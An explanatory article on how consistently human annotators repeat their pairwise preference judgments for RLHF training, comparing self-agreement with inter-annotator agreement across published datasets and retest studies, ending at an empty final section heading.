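# Test-retest flip rates and self-agreement in language model preference labels

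## Preference labels, flips and three explanations for them

A preference label records an annotator's judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better than the other. Companies that build chatbots collect many such labels to train their models, because people can often say which of two poems or pieces of advice they prefer even when there is no correct answer. A label deserves more weight if the same person would make the same choice when shown the same two responses again, but developers seldom check this.

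### From a choice to a score

The usual way of training on these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs with a winner and a loser. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model produced new responses, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, so the contractors' rankings affected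 the finished chatbot only through those scores.

To get from choices to numbers, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives it as the most common basis for training reward models. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that an annotator picks A is the logistic function of the difference:

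P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that A is chosen depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal, about 80 percent when A's reward is 1.4 points higher, and about 90 percent when it is 2.2 points higher. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single label gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. Repeating the comparison would reveal the strength. An annotator who picked A 80 times in 100 would have a choice probability, p, of about 0.8. Hardly anyone collects repeated labels, however. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT project were labelled by only one contractor each, because of cost. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025)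 notes that most comparisons in a well-known set of judgments on summaries of Reddit posts also have only one annotator. It is even rarer for the same person to label a comparison twice.

The probability in the formula can be read in two ways. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the usual reading, in which an annotator is drawn at random from the population. Each annotator has a fixed answer, so chance enters only through who judges, and nobody would ever reverse a judgment. The paper adds that the same formula also follows if the chance lies in the act of comparing, in which case every annotator would reverse some of the time. A dataset with one label per pair fits both readings equally well.

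### Counting reversals

A flip occurs when an annotator sees the same pair twice and prefers A the first time and B the second, or the other way round. The flip rate is the share of repeated pairs on which this happens. Self-agreement (also called intra-annotator agreement) is the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same answer twice. Inter-annotator agreement is the share of items on which two different annotators give the same answer. In public RLHF datasets, it mostly lies between 60 and 75 percent.

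Suppose an annotator picks A with probability p on each occasion, and the second answer does not depend on the first. The chance of A followed by B is p(1−p), and the chance of B followed by A is the same, so the flip rate is 2p(1−p).

| Choice probability p | Reward difference in Bradley-Terry | Flip rate | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
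| 0.80 | 1.4 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 9.5% | 90.5% |

The flip rates are higher than most people would guess. An annotator who favours A by four to one still flips on almost a third of repeats. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) severely criticise preference data, yet they accept that someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts can have a weak preference worth training on. That person would flip 37.5 percent of the time, so a high flip rate does not by itself make the labels worthless.

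Different patterns of labeling can also produce the same average flip rate. A rate of 32 percent could come from an annotator who prefers one response with probability p = 0.8 on every pair, or from one who chooses with even odds on 64 percent of the pairs and always gives the same label on the rest.

The formula also assumes that the two answers are independent. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which lowers the flip rate without making the preference any firmer. A preference that changes over time can also violate the assumption. The psychologist Birnbaum (2013) gives a hypothetical example in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*. One person faces the same choice twice in each of 20 blocks of questions, and picks A both times in the first eight blocks and B both times in the other twelve. The overall share for B is 0.6,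 so the formula predicts reversals within 48 percent of blocks, but there are none because the person changed their mind only once, between blocks.

The same arithmetic connects self-agreement with agreement between people. If every annotator has a probability p of 0.8 of choosing A on some pair, two of them agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, and each agrees with their own earlier answer equally often. If instead 80 percent of annotators always choose A and 20 percent always choose B, two annotators drawn at random still agree 68 percent of the time, but self-agreement is 100 percent. When answers are independent, the gap between the two figures equals twice the variance of p across annotators, so it measures how much their lasting preferences differ. Without a figure for self-agreement, 68 percent agreement between annotators could mean that they hold different views or that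 each is unsure.

Raw percentages also need a correction for chance, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the result by one minus chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten chatbot users repeated 75 judgments and chose the same side in 51, a self-agreement of 68 percent. For a two-way choice where A and B come up equally often, chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36.

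The correction depends on how lopsided the answers are. If an annotator picks the left-hand response 70 percent of the time on both occasions, chance agreement rises to 0.58 and the same 68 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.24.

### Three explanations for one flip

In an invented example, a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a message to a landlord about a broken boiler. Response A is three polite sentences. Response B is twice as long, lists the days without heating and asks for a repair date. An annotator prefers A on Monday and B on Thursday.

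She may have preferred A all along and clicked on the left out of habit on Thursday, after the two responses had swapped sides on the screen. This is noise, or error around a settled preference. Birnbaum lists other causes, including misreading the problem and misremembering one's own decision. If noise is the explanation, Thursday's label is wrong, and whoever trains the model should try to find it or limit its effect. Collecting more labels on the same pair and taking the majority would usually correct it.

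Other remedies are statistical. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume that annotators first form a true preference and that some outside factor, such as distraction, then reverses the label with probability ε. (They use "flip" for this corruption, not for a reversal on retest.) If p is the probability of the recorded choice without such flips, the probability with them is (1−ε)p + ε(1−p), and their method trains on this mixture instead of p. It estimates ε separately for each pair, from features such as the length of the responses and the gap between the model's own scores for them. A pair has no influence on training when ε is one half, and above one half the method treats the label as reversed.

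But perhaps the annotator finds the two messages about equally good. A is courteous and B is more likely to get the boiler fixed, so her choice depends on which of these she notices first. This is near-indifference, with p close to one half. Neither label is a mistake, so better attention checks would achieve little. The trainer needs to learn that the two responses deserve nearly the same reward, but fitting a Bradley-Terry model to a single label pushes their rewards apart.

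Developers often discard such pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, cite Meta's Llama 3 models as an example. Their own experiments on translation and summarization used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They show why developers discard these pairs: adding closely matched pairs, each with a nominal winner, made performance worse. When the researchers marked the pairs as ties and used a version of DPO that allows for ties, adding them no longer hurt performance. Halpern and colleagues instead train on the fraction of annotators who chose each response. Repeated answers from one annotator would give a similar fraction.

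The annotator's preference may also have changed between Monday and Thursday. Suppose her own landlord ignored a polite note, so she now favours firm messages and will still favour them next month. This is a changing preference, in which her ranking differs between the two occasions and the new ranking persists for a while. Both labels were right when she gave them. Averaging them produces a near-tie, which was not her view on either day, and treating Thursday's answer as an error preserves a view she has dropped. The trainer needs dated labels and a way to give recent ones more weight.

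*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) criticizes standard methods for treating changed preferences as label noise and learning equally from old and new labels. It proposes a form of DPO for preferences that drift, which beat ordinary DPO by over 10 percent in accuracy on one dataset with gradual drift. This is evidence that the method works where preferences drift, but it doesn't show how much annotators' preferences drift in practice.

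Constructed preferences do not fit neatly into these explanations. Psychologists have long argued that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever is salient at that moment. Such a preference can change with the wording or the order of the options, even when the annotator is paying attention and has had no lasting change of mind. In a simple retest it looks much like near-indifference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish it from what survey researchers call a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no view at all. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, but for constructed preferences they recommend designing the question better. They object to fitting one richer noise model to everything because it would lose this distinction.

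Asking an annotator the same question twice does not show which explanation is right. An annotator who firmly prefers A but slips 10 percent of the time chooses A with probability p = 0.9 and flips on 18 percent of repeats. A careful annotator with only a moderate preference for A can have the same p and flip rate. Telling these cases apart takes a design with more repeats, such as some within a session and some across sessions.

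### What ties do to the count

Only some labelling scales let annotators rate two responses as equal. In his RLHF lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, where annotators had to favour one response. The choice of scale can change the flip rate substantially even when an annotator's preferences stay the same.

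A person who finds two responses equally good flips half the time on a forced choice. If she can also declare a tie, she might do so half the time and otherwise pick A or B at random, as Chen and colleagues assume for evenly matched responses. She then picks A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.25, so she reverses her choice on 2 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 12.5 percent, of repeats. On another 50 percent, she moves into or out of a tie. Her flip rate is three quarters lower than on the forced choice, but her self-agreement also falls, from 50 percent to 37.5 percent.

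Moves to or from a tie therefore need their own count. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares pools of annotators, similarly counts a reversal only when both pools name a winner and the winners differ. Chatbot rankings often count a tie as half a win and half a loss instead, a convention described in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). In a retest, a move from A to a tie would then count as half a flip, and two such moves would count as much as one complete reversal.

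The flip rate also depends on which pairs are counted. Suppose that out of 100 repeated pairs an annotator reverses on 15, moves to or from a tie on 25 and gives the same answer on 60. The flip rate is 15 percent of all pairs, but 20 percent if the tie moves are excluded and the unchanged answers all named a winner. Self-agreement is 60 percent either way, and the remaining 40 percent includes tie moves as well as flips. The 68 percent self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't give an exact flip rate either. All 75 first judgments named a winner, but the scale had an "about the same" option, so the 24 that failed to repeat may include moves to a tie. The flip rate there is at most 32 percent.

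## Agreement between different annotators in public RLHF datasets

The range of 60 to 75 percent comes mainly from a few papers published from 2019 to 2023. These papers measured agreement in different ways, sometimes comparing annotators with researchers or with a majority vote instead of with each other.

### Where the range comes from

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts, such as the happiest continuation of a story or the best summary of a Reddit post. The paper's authors agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. Guessing would produce 25 percent agreement, so kappa is about 0.48, which corresponds to 74 percent agreement on a two-way choice. The hired labelers agreed with each other on only 38 percent of story continuations and 46 percent of summaries. (The main text gives these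 two numbers as agreement between authors and labelers, but the appendix gives 44 and 38 percent for that comparison.) Ziegler and colleagues say that ambiguous tasks make "consistent labeling" difficult even for honest people. Their figures compare different people, so they don't show whether any of them would have repeated their own choices.

OpenAI's later projects found higher agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers comparing pairs of summaries agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6 percent agreement among the labelers who produced the training data. They also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. Those labelers agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, so screening doesn't seem to explain the high agreement.

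The most widely repeated figure, 63 percent, comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. It measures agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, but later papers sometimes misreport it as agreement among the crowdworkers, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. On the other hand, the dataset leaves out comparisons where the crowdworker chose the weakest available preference, which should have raised agreement. Anthropic had picked its crowdworkers for their writing and let them use their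 own idea of helpfulness, so these crowdworkers had less reason than OpenAI's labelers to share the researchers' standards.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois et al., 2023), which presents a toolkit that replaces annotators with language models to make experiments cheaper, reports 66 percent agreement between one annotator's forced choice and the majority of three others. A majority is usually easier to agree with than a single person. If the annotators are random draws from one pool, 66 percent agreement with a majority corresponds to between 62 and 66 percent agreement between two individuals. The annotators were the 16 of 34 candidates who had agreed with the authors on more than 70 percent of test questions.

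Dubois and colleagues wanted their simulated annotators to be inconsistent with themselves as well as with each other, so they reversed 25 percent of the simulated choices at random. A person with a settled preference whose choices were reversed at this rate would flip on 37.5 percent of repeats. But their human benchmark was the rate at which one annotator disagreed with the majority of three others. That rate was about 35 percent, and it includes both a person's own inconsistency and differences between people.

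Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65 percent of comparisons when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00 percent for helpfulness and 66.53 percent for safety. To give an overall preference, each annotator has to decide how much safety should count against helpfulness, and annotators may weigh the two differently.

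| Source | Who is compared | Form of the choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Authors with each other | Best of four, no ties | 61–62% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Labelers with each other | Best of four, no ties | 38–46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | Pair, indifferent answers left out | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers with each other | Ranking of four to nine | 72.6% and 77.3% |
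| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | Pair, weakest preferences left out | about 63% |
| Dubois and colleagues | One annotator with a majority of three | Pair, no ties | 66% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with each other | Pair, one overall preference | 61.65% |

### Quality checks in the summarization project

Of these papers, Stiennon and colleagues give the fullest account of how agreement varies, and they worked hard to raise it. New labelers practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The company kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and it ran a chat room where they could discuss hard cases. Training therefore accounts for some of the 72 percent agreement between labelers.

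The researchers compared their own labels with the labelers' on pairs of summaries from one fairly small model, for which the researchers had labeled the most data. On these pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (standard error 4 points). Given those errors, the difference isn't good evidence that labelers agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73 percent of the time.

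Labelers and researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained model. Agreement rose to about 85 percent when the most proficient labelers judged the easiest comparisons, which were between a summary from an earlier model and one written by a person. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other 65 to 80 percent of the time and often disagreed about close pairs.

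One of the paper's examples shows how this happens. A bride-to-be writes on Reddit that she dreads shopping for a dress without her mother and is having trouble with her bridal party. The first summary mentions both problems but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The second is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. They had instructions to value both accuracy and a good representation of the post, but were left to learn the exact trade-off through practice and feedback.

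Researchers agreed with each other about 95 percent of the time on cases they had discussed. Discussion can reveal an error that someone missed or settle how much an inaccuracy should matter, but it can also lead people to defer to a colleague. We therefore can't infer from the rise in agreement how much of the original disagreement was error.

OpenAI also tried removing the labels it trusted least. Labels given with low confidence were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the workers with the lowest agreement rates didn't help either. This would make sense if most disagreement came from close pairs rather than a few careless workers, but removing labels also leaves the reward model with less data.

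The researchers also checked for changes over time by including comparisons between the same earlier model and the human-written summaries in most batches. The share of labelers preferring one over the other stayed roughly constant. This is evidence against a general shift in standards, but it is little evidence that individual labelers were consistent, because changes of mind in opposite directions would cancel out.

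### Newer datasets

Figures from 2026 suggest that agreement still depends heavily on the task. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, with a kappa of about 0.43, which implies chance agreement of about 50 percent, as in a forced choice between two reports. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information, reports 78.1 percent agreement between annotators on 1,350 pairs, with a kappa of 0.606. This implies chance agreement of about 44 percent, which is lower than expected with only two possible answers, so a third answer, such as a tie, was probably counted too.

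The very high agreement in HelpSteer3, Nvidia's collection of over 40,000 preference pairs, reflects how the company filtered the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. Nvidia then kept only the three scores closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points. Two annotators could still favour opposite responses in the final data, but only if both had chosen "slightly better". *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) points out that outsiders can't reconstruct the original set of pairs because Nvidia filtered the data before release.

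Two other recent datasets have many annotators per item but no published agreement percentage to compare with the older ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) introduces Infinity-Chat, where 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests. Annotators often disagreed widely, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the available answers. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. They chose among four responses, so chance agreement would be about 25 percent. Most of the responses were written by a model instructed to represent diverse values, partly because the designers wanted to capture disagreement. The same paper lists only one annotator per prompt for HH-RLHF and for PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with chatbots.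 Most public preference data therefore can't be used to measure how often annotators agree.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that most disagreement reflects differences in what people want, not mistakes. They obtained the individual labels for two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, three to five annotators scored the two responses in each pair separately, and the researchers treated the response with the higher score as the preferred one.

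"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every answer was a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report a much higher value of 0.878 for a version of HelpSteer2, but that version was filtered and its annotators were asked to compare the responses directly.

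To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them classified 50 more pairs from each, and a pair could have several causes. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting contributed to 20 and 32 percent, respectively, and requests that could reasonably mean two things to 20 and 22 percent. In one such request, a user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a server, and the other acts as one by showing a command prompt. Errors in a response, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14 and 24 percent.

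Annotators' own explanations give a somewhat different impression. Nvidia asked the people who directly compared HelpSteer2 responses to write their reasons, and a language model sorted them. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9 percent mentioned stylistic factors. The conflict is smaller than it looks because length and complexity were counted separately. The reasons also covered pairs everyone agreed on, and the guidelines had told annotators to focus on substance, which may have discouraged them from mentioning style.

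The bigger difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. When annotators disagree about two responses of different lengths, some may reliably prefer short answers and others long ones. Or all of them may be torn, and choose according to whether they notice the brevity or the detail first. The two messages to the landlord about the broken boiler would fall into the length category in either case. Zhang and colleagues make a good case that disagreement isn't mostly random clicking, but calling it a difference in individual taste assumes that each annotator would give the same answer again.

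### Disagreement without different tastes

A short derivation shows why the gap between self-agreement and inter-annotator agreement equals twice the variance of the choice probability. Take one pair of responses and let pᵢ be the probability that annotator i chooses A. The annotator gives the same answer twice with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². Write m for the average of pᵢ across annotators. Average self-agreement is then

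1 − 2m + 2 × (average of pᵢ²)

Two different annotators, i and j, give the same answer with probability pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ). For two people picked at random from a large pool, this averages to

1 − 2m + 2m²

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

self-agreement − inter-annotator agreement = 2 × (average of pᵢ² − m²)

The part in brackets is the variance of the choice probability across annotators. Averaging both sides over all pairs in a dataset gives the same equation, with the average variance in place of the variance for a single pair. Suppose half the annotators choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.6. Their average self-agreement is 67 percent and their agreement with each other is 62.5 percent. The gap of 4.5 points is twice the variance of 0.0225.

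OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, so their self-agreement could be anywhere from 72 percent, if their tastes were the same, to 100 percent.

The result requires that repeat answers be independent, that different annotators answer independently, and that both kinds of agreement come from the same pool of people judging the same pairs. For instance, subtracting OpenAI's 72 percent from the 68 percent self-agreement in the small chatbot retest would be wrong and would give an impossible negative variance.

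Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of labelers in the held-out group 69.6 percent of the time. The small drop is indirect evidence that the groups had similar preferences on average. But the models did not take the labeler's identity as input, so the test could easily miss differences between individuals within a group.

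### One labeler against a majority of three

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether combining labels improves agreement with researchers. On comparisons with enough labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three labelers did so 77 percent of the time.

Suppose everybody shares one preference on each pair, but each labeler and researcher independently departs from it with probability e. Two people disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so 72 percent agreement means that 2e(1 − e) = 0.28, and e is about 17 percent. A majority of three labelers is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 7.6 percent. The majority would then agree with a researcher 78 percent of the time.

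Suppose instead that 44 percent of pairs are so clear that everyone gives the same answer, and the other 56 percent are coin-flips. Two people still agree 72 percent of the time (44 percent plus half of 56). A majority of three also matches a fourth person 72 percent of the time, because three coin-flips predict a fourth no better than one does. The observed 77 percent is much closer to the first case, but a mixture in which about a fifth of the pairs are coin-flips and people err 13 percent of the time on the rest would also predict 77 percent. The paper reports sampling error of a few points for its other agreement figures, and a similar error here would allow quite different mixtures.

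This calculation also bears on the common claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a model can do. The paper on research reports calls its 71.4 percent agreement between experts a "practical upper bound" for models trained on those labels. That holds if experts either all agree on a pair or split evenly at random. But if experts share a preference and each errs about 17 percent of the time, a model that always gave the shared answer would match an individual expert on 83 percent of pairs. In *ReFigBench* (2026), where people compared reconstructions of scientific figures, an automated judge agreed with individual annotators 72.4 percent of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other on only 59.1 percent of 154 shared pairs. The comparison is loose because the judge's figure excludes ties and the human figure may include them.

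However, the gain from using a majority doesn't show whether people disagree because of error or taste. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 83 percent of people firmly prefer one summary and 17 percent the other. If labelers and researchers are drawn at random from that population, two of them still agree 72 percent of the time, and a majority of three labelers still agrees with a researcher 78 percent of the time. Only repeated judgments by the same people would distinguish error from taste.

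## Ten chatbot users who judged the same response pairs again after three days

The most direct retest of chatbot preferences is a small part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a paper about personalization. The paper examines whether people prefer a chatbot's answers when it draws on what it knows about them. Ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later, and the paper uses the results to select training labels.

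### How the retest worked

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants ran a prepared prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile of themselves and a list of their recent questions. They also entered events from the past month, such as a trip to the cinema. For each question, software retrieved nine of these memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote two responses, one with the memories and one without.

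One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. The response generated without memories contained general advice and a question about what "them" meant. The other, generated with access to a note about a Spider-Man trilogy, suggested one film a night. The participant rated the second response "slightly better". Another participant, who needed to finish a presentation, rated a general schedule "much better" than one built around their most productive time of day.

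Participants were instructed to choose the response they would prefer to receive, using five possible answers from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. A language model had screened the pairs and kept, for each person, the 15 whose responses differed most because of memory. This probably removed many pairs whose responses were too alike to choose between, though two very different responses can still be equally good.

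In the second session, participants saw the same questions and stored responses, but not their earlier choices. The paper doesn't mention whether the responses swapped sides. If they stayed in place, a habit of clicking on the left would have made people look more consistent than they were.

### How often people chose the same response

The researchers reported self-agreement separately for pairs that people had first judged "slightly better" and "much better". They ignored changes in strength, so a move from "much better" to "slightly better" counted as agreement.

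| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals treat the 75 repeats as independent, but each person contributed 7.5 on average, and some people are probably more consistent than others. If outcomes from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the overall interval would widen to about 54 to 80 percent.

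Strong preferences were also more common among the repeated pairs than in the main study. Users first answered "much better" for 61 percent of the repeated pairs. In the main study, the researchers kept 291 of the 673 judgments that named a winner, or 43 percent, as clear preferences. Weighting the two retest rates by the main study's proportions lowers self-agreement from 68 to about 65 percent.

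None of the first answers in the retest were ties. This is unlikely to be chance, because 148 of the 821 judgments in the main study, or 18 percent, were "about the same". The researchers probably chose only pairs with a winner. They collected 75 repeats and counted all of them in their results, so they don't seem to have dropped any that ended in a tie. They don't report how many of the 24 failures were ties.

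If people chose "about the same" on 18 percent of repeats, 13 or 14 of the 24 failures would be ties. That would leave 10 or 11 reversals and lower the flip rate from 32 percent to about 14 percent. The true number of ties may be lower, because people strongly preferred one response in most of these pairs the first time.

The study has no inter-annotator figure to compare with the 68 percent. Each participant judged responses about their own life, so a second person could not have judged in their place.

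### Strong preferences that did not repeat

The users did not repeat 12 of their 46 "much better" judgments. Near-indifference doesn't explain these well, because someone who finds two responses about equally good should not call one much better. If all twelve were reversals, near-indifference could account for them only if the users had been evenly torn on about half of the pairs they judged this way.

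That could happen if people use "much better" loosely. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) has some evidence on this from choices between two versions of an app screen. Strong choices matched the majority 77.7 percent of the time and weak choices 66.9 percent, so the stated strength was somewhat informative. But participants had different thresholds for calling a preference strong. These figures compare people with a majority, so they don't show whether one person uses the scale the same way from day to day.

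Careless errors could also explain the twelve failures, but only if they were common. If everyone had a settled preference and all twelve failures were reversals, people would have had to pick the response they liked less about 15 percent of the time in each session. That seems high for a study with attention checks, in which people read answers to their own questions.

Alternatively, the preferences may have changed. In the first session, participants had just gone through their profiles and recalled events from the past month. A response that mentioned those events might have seemed thoughtful then and intrusive three days later. This could be a lasting change of mind or a preference formed from whatever stood out that day.

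The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about −7 to 37. If strength made no difference to repeatability, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in six. The scale also favours strong preferences, because one step down from "much better" is still a preference for the same response, while one step down from "slightly better" is a tie.

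### Training only on the strong preferences

The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 clear preferences, citing the low consistency of the "slightly better" answers. This excluded 382 judgments that had named a winner. They didn't train a second model on all 673 for comparison, so it is unclear whether excluding the weaker preferences helped. OpenAI's summarization project had gotten better results by keeping its low-confidence labels.

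Their model predicted 72.8 percent of the choices of people it had not trained on, which they describe as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9 percent. But a model's accuracy can exceed self-agreement, just as it can exceed agreement between experts. An annotator who picks their usual favourite 85 percent of the time on every pair has a self-agreement of about 74 percent, yet a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 85 percent of the time, 12 points more often than theirs.

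The model did much better on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident, matching 88.8 percent of the labels. No model could do this if people chose at random on those pairs, and if repeat answers are independent, self-agreement there should be at least 80 percent. Slips spread evenly over all pairs would limit accuracy to about 85 percent, so the higher figure suggests that unstable judgments may be concentrated on particular pairs, as they would be if people were torn on some and sure about others. But a quarter of the data is only about 73 pairs, too few to distinguish 88.8 percent from 85.

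### Similarity ratings changed less

People were more consistent in a study that asked how similar two responses were. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated response pairs from Infinity-Chat on a five-point scale. They first rated overall similarity, and a day later rated similarity of meaning and of form separately. In each round, every annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the responses' positions swapped and at least 12 other items in between.

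Out of 24 repeats for each kind of rating, annotators gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No score changed by more than one point. Two annotators were within one point of each other in only 78 to 84 percent of comparisons, so annotators agreed more closely with their own earlier ratings than with each other's.

On a five-point preference scale, a reversal takes a move of at least two points, for example from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better". A "much better" judgment also has to move at least two points to leave its side, even if it only becomes a tie. So the chatbot users moved by at least two points in every reversal and in each of the twelve "much better" judgments that did not stay on the same side.

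The chatbot users' judgments were therefore less stable, but the two studies differ in several ways. Qiu and colleagues told annotators not to consider which response was better, so they didn't have to weigh a friendly tone against a missing fact. Their annotators also saw the repeats in the same round, when they might still remember their first ratings. The chatbot users' three-day gap gave them more time to forget their first judgments or change their minds.

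### An earlier retest with translations

Machine translation researchers repeated items to measure self-agreement well before chatbots became popular. One of their studies is close to RLHF because it used the judgments to train a model that scored translations. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked 14 university students to compare English translations of German sentences from TED talks. The students judged 400 pairs and could answer "no preference". A random 100 of the pairs appeared twice, in different sections of the task.

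The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Average self-agreement was 0.51, and agreement between students was 0.24. If there were only two possible answers and both were equally common, these values would mean that about 75 and 62 percent of judgments matched. The conversion is rough because it ignores the "no preference" option.

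Both figures come from the same group doing the same task, so they can be compared. Based on the rough percentages, they differ by about 13 points. Half of that gap, about 0.07, is the variance between students in the probability of picking the first translation. On a typical pair, a student's probability would then differ from the group average by about 0.26. The students had substantial lasting differences, but each was also far from consistent.

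Self-agreement varied a lot between students, with a standard deviation of 0.21. When the researchers kept only the five most consistent students, average self-agreement rose to 0.73 and agreement between students rose to 0.39, so some of the original disagreement probably came from inconsistent individuals. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others did not shrink, however, so even consistent students often disagreed with each other. Selecting students for their high scores somewhat exaggerates their self-agreement, and five is a very small group.

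Students reported that the hardest comparisons were between translations that were similar, or similarly bad. When the researchers removed the pairs with the most varied answers, keeping at least 70 percent of all pairs, self-agreement rose only from 0.51 to 0.57, and agreement between students from 0.24 to 0.35.

Another 16 students rated the same translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Their self-agreement was 0.40, lower than for the side-by-side comparisons, but the difference could be due to chance. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that seeing two translations together gives people more cues for judging consistently.

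### Why there are so few retests

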